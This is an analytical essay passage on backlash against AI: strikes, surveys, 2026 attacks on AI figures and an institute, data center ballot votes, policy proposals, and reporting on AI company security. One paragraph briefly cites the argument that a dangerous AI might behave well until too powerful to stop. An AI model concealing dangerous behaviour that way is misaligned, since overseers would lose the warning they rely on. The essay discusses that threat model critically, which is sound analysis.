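Strikes are better evidence of commitment than surveys, because strikers give up pay. About 11,500 film and television writers in the United States struck from May to September 2023, and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck from July to November. Both strikes were partly about AI and partly about pay, especially from streaming.

The writers' 2023 contract restricted the use of AI without banning it. Studios could not treat AI-generated text as a writer's work, which made it harder for them to generate a script with AI and pay a writer a lower rate to polish it. Studios also had to tell writers when they handed over AI-generated material. They could not require writers to use AI, but writers could choose to use it with the studio's consent.

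The actors won a right to consent and payment when a studio creates or uses a digital replica of them. Studios could still replace a human actor with a wholly synthetic one if they notified the union and gave it a chance to bargain. New contracts replaced both agreements in 2026. A union keeps terms like these only if it can defend them in each round of bargaining. They govern how a studio makes a show but don't stop it from making fewer shows.

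In October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers closed ports on the US East and Gulf coasts for three days in a dispute over pay and an older kind of automation. The strike ended when employers offered to raise pay by about 62 percent over six years, but the two sides did not agree on automation until January 2025. Their contract kept a ban on fully automated equipment and guaranteed new jobs when employers brought in certain semi-automated machines. The dockworkers won these terms before machines had displaced most of them.

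Writers, actors and dockworkers had strong unions and could shut down an industry. Most people who fear AI cannot, since only about one in ten US workers belongs to a union, and a graduate who has never been hired has no employer to strike against. These disputes therefore show what happens when workers have a lawful remedy, while the argument that job loss leads to unrest mainly concerns people without one. Freelancers and non-union office workers are in a somewhat similar position to the Luddites, who could rarely strike on a large scale.

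### Refusing to use AI at work

Workers can also resist AI on their own, by quietly not using it. The best-known figures come from Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses. In a 2025 survey it commissioned from the research firm Workplace Intelligence, 31 percent of employees admitted to "sabotaging" their company's AI strategy, as did 41 percent of younger employees.

The word covered people who merely refused to use AI tools or their output, though it suggests machine-breaking. Some may have feared for their jobs, and others may have found the software bad at the work. Writer also has a commercial interest in persuading executives that AI projects fail because of staff resistance that a better product could overcome. The survey is reasonable evidence that many employees do not cooperate with their employers' AI plans, but poor evidence of a new Luddite movement.

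### Attacks on people and buildings

The strikes were lawful and partly about jobs, but the best-known attacks of 2026 were crimes whose stated motives had little to do with jobs.

On April 6, 2026, someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data center project, and left a note opposing data centers. Nobody was hurt, and police announced no arrest in the following days. There is no evidence that concern about AI's effect on jobs motivated the attack. The note did not mention lost work, and people object to data centers for many other reasons.

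Four days later, a man allegedly attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Nobody was hurt there either. Police arrested a 20-year-old, and prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and other offenses. He had written about the danger that AI would cause human extinction. Even a generous policy for displaced workers would not have addressed that stated grievance.

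The third attack was on Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Late on September 15, 2026, about 10 people smashed windows and sprayed graffiti on the building, according to police statements in The Canadian Press' *Offices of Montreal-based artificial intelligence institute vandalized, one arrested* (2026). Global News' *10 people suspected of vandalism at AI institute in Montreal* (2026) notes that an AI summit was just beginning. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that vandals also damaged a nearby AI company's building, and that one piece of graffiti called for burning data centers. Police arrested a 25-year-old woman near the scene and later released her without conditions.

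The Montreal attack comes closest to unrest, as distinct from individual violence, because a group carried it out. Police described broken windows and painted walls, so the headline's "ransack" is too strong. Wilkins presents the attack as a small example of popular anger at AI and a warning of what people will do if elected officials keep ignoring them. An attack by ten people who left only slogans is not enough evidence for that reading. The target doesn't suggest a labor dispute either, since Mila does research and no one has reported that it replaced any of the attackers with software.

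## What backlash does to AI governance

### Votes against data centers

Opposition to AI has so far most clearly affected where companies can build data centers. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local data center measures, according to a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters backed restrictions or bans in all but one. Ohio had 21 measures. Four communities there banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and at least five others banned all data centers.

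Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, counts 13 states rather than 10. Some of these votes rejected a proposed project. Others took place in towns that had no project yet, but where residents had seen what happened in neighboring towns.

Some of the pressure has reached state government. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for a pause in data center construction, and the incoming governor of Texas urged her predecessor to impose a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. A network of groups linked to Leading the Future, a political fund with donors from the AI industry, spent millions of dollars on the elections with little success. Still, Ruddock cautions that one issue rarely decides a statewide race, and very few voters seem to have based their choice on AI.

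In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in early 2026 for a federal moratorium on new AI data centers. A few months earlier, Sanders had warned in a report that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026, *Meeting the Coming Wave*). Job loss is therefore part of the case for a federal moratorium, at least for Sanders.

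Job loss is much harder to find in the local campaigns. Trapnell lists voters' worries as water and electricity demand, land use, noise, and strain on the grid, and mentions jobs only as a benefit data centers can bring. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasizes utility costs and pollution, which Black environmental organizers had been fighting for years. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds local control and, more vaguely, the economic impact of AI. An organizer in El Paso told Ruddock that rural Texans resented hearing there was no money for schools while data centers received billions. These are journalists' summaries, not exit polls, and some voters could have supported a ban because they feared for their jobs without telling a reporter.

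The November votes seem to contradict Andrew Hall, who saw no backlash in May 2026 and expected none until unemployment rose by two points. By November, dozens of towns had made concrete demands while unemployment was at 4.0 percent. But *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* had already cited the writer Matthew Yglesias's argument that opposition to data centers is mostly about people not wanting large buildings near them. If Yglesias is right, the votes are consistent with Hall's prediction and are little evidence of how people will react to losing work.

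### Where a blocked data center goes

A data center ban in Granville, Ohio, may protect the town's water and electricity bills, but it doesn't protect anyone's job there, because AI software can run far from the workers it replaces. A data center in Ohio, for example, can run software that replaces an accountant in Florida. Farm laborers who broke threshing machines had some chance of getting their winter work back, because each machine had to be on the farm where it replaced them.

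Blocking a data center in one town probably doesn't slow AI much. The developer can apply in another town or state, and may look for a place where opponents are less organized. The delay costs money, and the new site may be worse, but the computing power still gets built. Local bans would matter more if they spread until developers ran short of sites with enough land and electricity. A statewide pause in Georgia, where companies have been building heavily, would be a bigger obstacle than a ban in any single town.

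A federal moratorium would block new data center projects nationwide. Companies could still build abroad, and existing data centers would keep running, including more than 200 each in Ohio and Illinois. By limiting computing power, a moratorium might make AI more expensive and so slow job displacement somewhat, but it would also hold back uses of AI that threaten no one's job.

### What legislators propose

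National politicians mostly want more AI. Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched these for words related to AI and automation, then used a language model to pick out the 5,317 that dealt with AI and work and to classify what each speaker wanted done. In a check of 538 speeches, the model's labels for whether a speech concerned AI and work matched a human coder's 98 percent of the time.

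| Response | Examples | Share of responses mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | Help for firms adopting AI, infrastructure, national AI strategies | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | A say for workers, limits on surveillance, moratoria, robot taxes | 21.8% |
| Training | Reskilling, lifelong learning | 20.6% |
| Compensation | Unemployment insurance, basic income, shorter working hours | 2.3% |

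The shares come from a small debate, since only about one speech in 285 concerned AI and work. The restriction category also includes both legislators who want a human to review automated dismissals and those who want to ban a technology, so support for slowing AI is likely well below 21.8 percent.

The figure for compensation is surprising because research on automation has generally expected displaced workers to ask for it. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that the people who lose from AI may not yet be a large enough group to organize around. Another explanation is that many of these countries already have unemployment insurance, which legislators can defend or expand without mentioning AI.

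Parties differ mainly over whether AI is good for workers. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that expressed a clear view presented AI as a threat, and restricting it was the most common response. Greens were evenly split between restricting and enabling AI, while social democrats leaned toward enabling it. The radical right agreed with conservatives and liberals, presenting AI as an opportunity in at least 80 percent of its speeches that expressed a view.

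The European factory workers most exposed to robots had moved toward radical-right parties, which now want AI adopted faster. Chueri and Törnberg think these parties fit AI into a familiar story about national strength and the danger of falling behind. Their position may not last. Opposition parties are more inclined than governing parties to call AI a threat, and a radical-right party out of office would lose little by changing its position if its voters began losing work to AI.

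### Offers from the companies

AI companies have proposed more compensation than most legislators have. According to Hall, OpenAI suggested a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a robot tax, and a public wealth fund that AI companies would partly seed, in a paper of April 2026. In a paper of October 2025, Anthropic suggested sovereign wealth funds, taxes on computing power, and assistance for displaced workers modeled on a US program for people who lose their jobs to foreign trade.

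Hall gives three reasons why such offers will fail. First, Americans won their major social contracts through conflict. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers, for instance, designed the New Deal amid sit-down strikes and pressure from populists such as Huey Long. Second, the companies lack legitimacy, because they would be setting the terms of compensation for harm they had caused. Hall compares this to a settlement offer in a negotiation that has not begun. Third, once people lose their jobs, he expects them to ask for much more, including moratoria on AI in particular industries, a requirement that workers consent to automation, and perhaps the breakup of the largest AI companies.

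The Hollywood strikes support him on the first point, since writers and actors won their consent rules by stopping work. The Reform Act of 1832 is a less encouraging precedent, because the farm laborers whose riots helped bring it about did not get the vote. A settlement may require pressure from below, but the people who apply that pressure may have no control over the terms.

Hall's objection is also stronger against the companies as authors of policy than against their ideas. A legislature could adopt a wealth fund that OpenAI had suggested, change the terms and double the contribution. Hall doesn't want the companies to stop thinking about policy, and he worries that governments in a crisis will adopt whatever proposal is most readily available, including bad ones such as data center moratoria.

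He would rather have the companies publish data on how people use AI and which jobs it affects, so that workers can bargain with good information. He also suggests automatic commitments, such as a company agreeing now to share profits if measured unemployment passes a set level. This avoids paying for a disaster that may never happen, but someone still has to choose the level and negotiate the payment in advance, which amounts to a small social contract. If AI progresses rapidly, many people may also leave the labor force altogether, and a trigger tied to the unemployment rate would miss them.

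### Pay and the other reasons people work

Displaced workers might still be angry after a generous payment if they valued their jobs for more than the money. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. Jacobs works at Google DeepMind, which supported the research.

About a quarter of workers were attached to their jobs mainly because of the pay and benefits. A third valued the work for its own sake, 23 percent for the company of other people, and 17 percent for status. The proportions were similar among rich and poor workers and in white-collar and blue-collar jobs.

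Jacobs also asked how large a guaranteed income people would need to give up their jobs. Most would leave for their full current salary, but one in five would stay even if offered 120 percent of it. The typical worker who valued the job for its own sake wanted 80 percent of their salary, while the typical worker motivated by pay wanted 70 percent.

Workers motivated by status asked for the least, typically 60 percent. This is unexpected, given the research linking lost status to support for the radical right. Jacobs attributes it to their plans to seek status elsewhere, and 55 percent said they would start a business or look for another job. That would be harder if AI had also taken many other jobs.

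Jacobs concludes that a basic income may be necessary but not sufficient. The survey supports this, though it also shows that money matters a lot, since most people would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their full pay. A flat basic income would probably give a well-paid office worker far less than 70 percent of salary, so for many people the payment would be too small even without considering the loss of purpose. The question was also hypothetical and concerned leaving a job by choice, whereas a person laid off with the same income may feel discarded.

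In the survey, workers motivated by pay were the most pessimistic overall about AI's political effects and the most eager to tear down existing institutions. But among people who expected AI to damage work in their own industry, pessimism rose most steeply in those who valued their jobs for other reasons. If that pattern holds when jobs disappear, some of the people whose politics change most will be those whom compensation helps least. Restricting AI would let them keep the work itself, but it would mean giving up whatever the technology would have produced.

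### Using unemployment to win a ban

Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, argue that people worried about AI destroying humanity should consider letting AI displace workers. They want a lasting international ban on research into the most advanced AI, and they think angry workers are the most likely way to get one. Most others who write about displacement want to reduce it or the suffering it causes workers.

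The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that people will not support an AI ban until they have seen AI do harm, so safety work that prevents small accidents may make a ban less likely. Cappelen and colleagues would let accidents happen and use them as warnings. Sterri and Skjelbred object that a dangerous AI system might behave well until it was too powerful to stop, and so give no warning. Companies could also dismiss a minor accident as a fixable glitch.

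Mass job loss is harder to dismiss. Sterri and Skjelbred expect it to bring in unions, and perhaps small businesses, that have no interest in debates about extinction. Labor movements could then press many governments at once to sign and enforce a ban. But the losses have to come quickly, because if they are gradual, governments can calm people with small concessions, and workers may blame themselves for not learning new skills.

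In the short run, the strategy may mean supporting faster automation and opposing labor protections, taxes on AI and a basic income, because these policies would reduce the harm to workers. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," they write.

One objection is that this strategy harms workers in order to use them. Sterri and Skjelbred concede that it is "ethically dubious" but think it better than waiting for accidents. They say society generally permits firms to replace workers with machines, largely because automation benefits nearly everyone in the long run. That defense fits employers better than activists. An employer who automates usually doesn't want workers to suffer, while an activist who opposes unemployment benefits under this strategy needs the suffering to be bad enough to cause a revolt. The strategy also aims to stop AI before many of the long-run benefits arrive.

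Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that rapid unemployment could also bring authoritarian government, increase the number of skilled people willing to misuse AI, and raise the risk of war. But they argue that slowing automation first is unrealistic, because no coalition will form until workers feel threatened. They also argue that research would continue under a ban on using AI, so far more powerful systems would arrive all at once when the ban collapsed. They add that businesses have adopted AI slowly so far, which leaves room to speed up adoption before society is in danger.

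It is less clear where anger over AI job losses would be directed. It could benefit radical-right parties, which favor AI adoption. Workers who did blame AI might settle for something short of a ban, as Hollywood's unions did. Unions exist to protect their members' livelihoods, and they could get a good deal for those members while research on more powerful AI continued.

A backlash might also come too late, since a company can build a dangerous model long before most employers have reorganized around an ordinary one. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that investors need to see profits, so companies must keep releasing products, and those products will displace workers before anyone builds a dangerous model. But investors often fund companies that they don't expect to profit for years. Sterri and Skjelbred think slow adoption reduces the risk of social collapse, but it also makes dangerous systems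 more likely to arrive before the backlash.

The last problem is secrecy. Sterri and Skjelbred propose that some AI safety advocates speed up automation while others build alliances with labor, because workers are unlikely to follow people who helped put them out of work. They admit that the plan could be self-defeating if it became public, and leave open whether anyone could coordinate it in secret. Because they published the plan in an academic journal, safety advocates who approach unions may now have to explain that they aren't following it.

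### Protecting staff and watching critics

While politicians and companies argue over remedies, people who work in AI face threats of violence. On April 15, 2026, five days after the attack on Sam Altman's home, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that a senior executive was "going to be killed." He said he had come to warn someone, and the incident ended without violence or an arrest. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes this and several other threats against Anthropic and OpenAI staff, based on records examined for the *Wall Street Journal*. *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year* (Lin, 2026) reports that threats against AI executives rose sevenfold in 2026. That rise may have started from a small number, but companies and local officials still have reason to protect themselves.

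Veilleux-Lepage argues that many complaints about AI are legitimate, and that treating the people who make them as a security threat would probably produce more violence. Surveillance could persuade law-abiding critics that they have no lawful remedy left. The history of the Luddites partly contradicts him, since troops and hangings ended their movement. But the Swing Riots broke out less than 20 years later, and no democracy today could use the methods of 1812.

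His warning became more concrete in September 2026, when Boguslaw, a reporter for *The American Prospect*, wrote that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. Boguslaw cited a job listing for an intelligence specialist who would "identify, assess, track, and investigate" threats, with activism named alongside terrorism and crime. Boguslaw also cited a podcast in which an Anthropic security manager described getting an hour's notice that a protest had been moved forward, and using the time to take an executive into a hotel through a service entrance.

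The evidence is thinner than some headlines suggest. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic To Track Anti-AI Activists Before Crime Using 'Predictive' Surveillance* (2026) points out that nothing in the podcast indicates Anthropic investigated individual protesters or reported them to the police. The warning came from an outside firm, Samdesk, and there is no evidence that Anthropic used its own AI to watch the protest.

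Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment. Ulaş (2026) reports in *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle*, an article on a Turkish news site, that the company denies the claims. In July, Anthropic had told the *Wall Street Journal* that it tracks concerning behavior over time through a "person-of-interest process" to notice early when someone is becoming more dangerous.

In one case, Anthropic reported a user to San Francisco police after he told its chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a rifle and had Dario Amodei "in his sights." The company would not give police the messages, citing its own policy. The man later said he had been joking, and police did not arrest him. Eric Goldman, a law professor quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026), has some sympathy for the company, which could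 face serious liability if it ignored a threat and someone then carried it out. He also expects AI companies to report more innocent people as public hatred of the companies grows.

Reporting a man who says he has a rifle and a target is easy to defend, though police could have judged the threat better if they had seen the messages. Steering an executive around a demonstration is also reasonable, and it stops nobody from protesting. Keeping files on people because they organize or attend protests would be much harder to justify, and the public evidence does not show that Anthropic does this. But a job listing that lists activism alongside terrorism gives protesters reason to suspect it, and some may decide it is safer to stay home.
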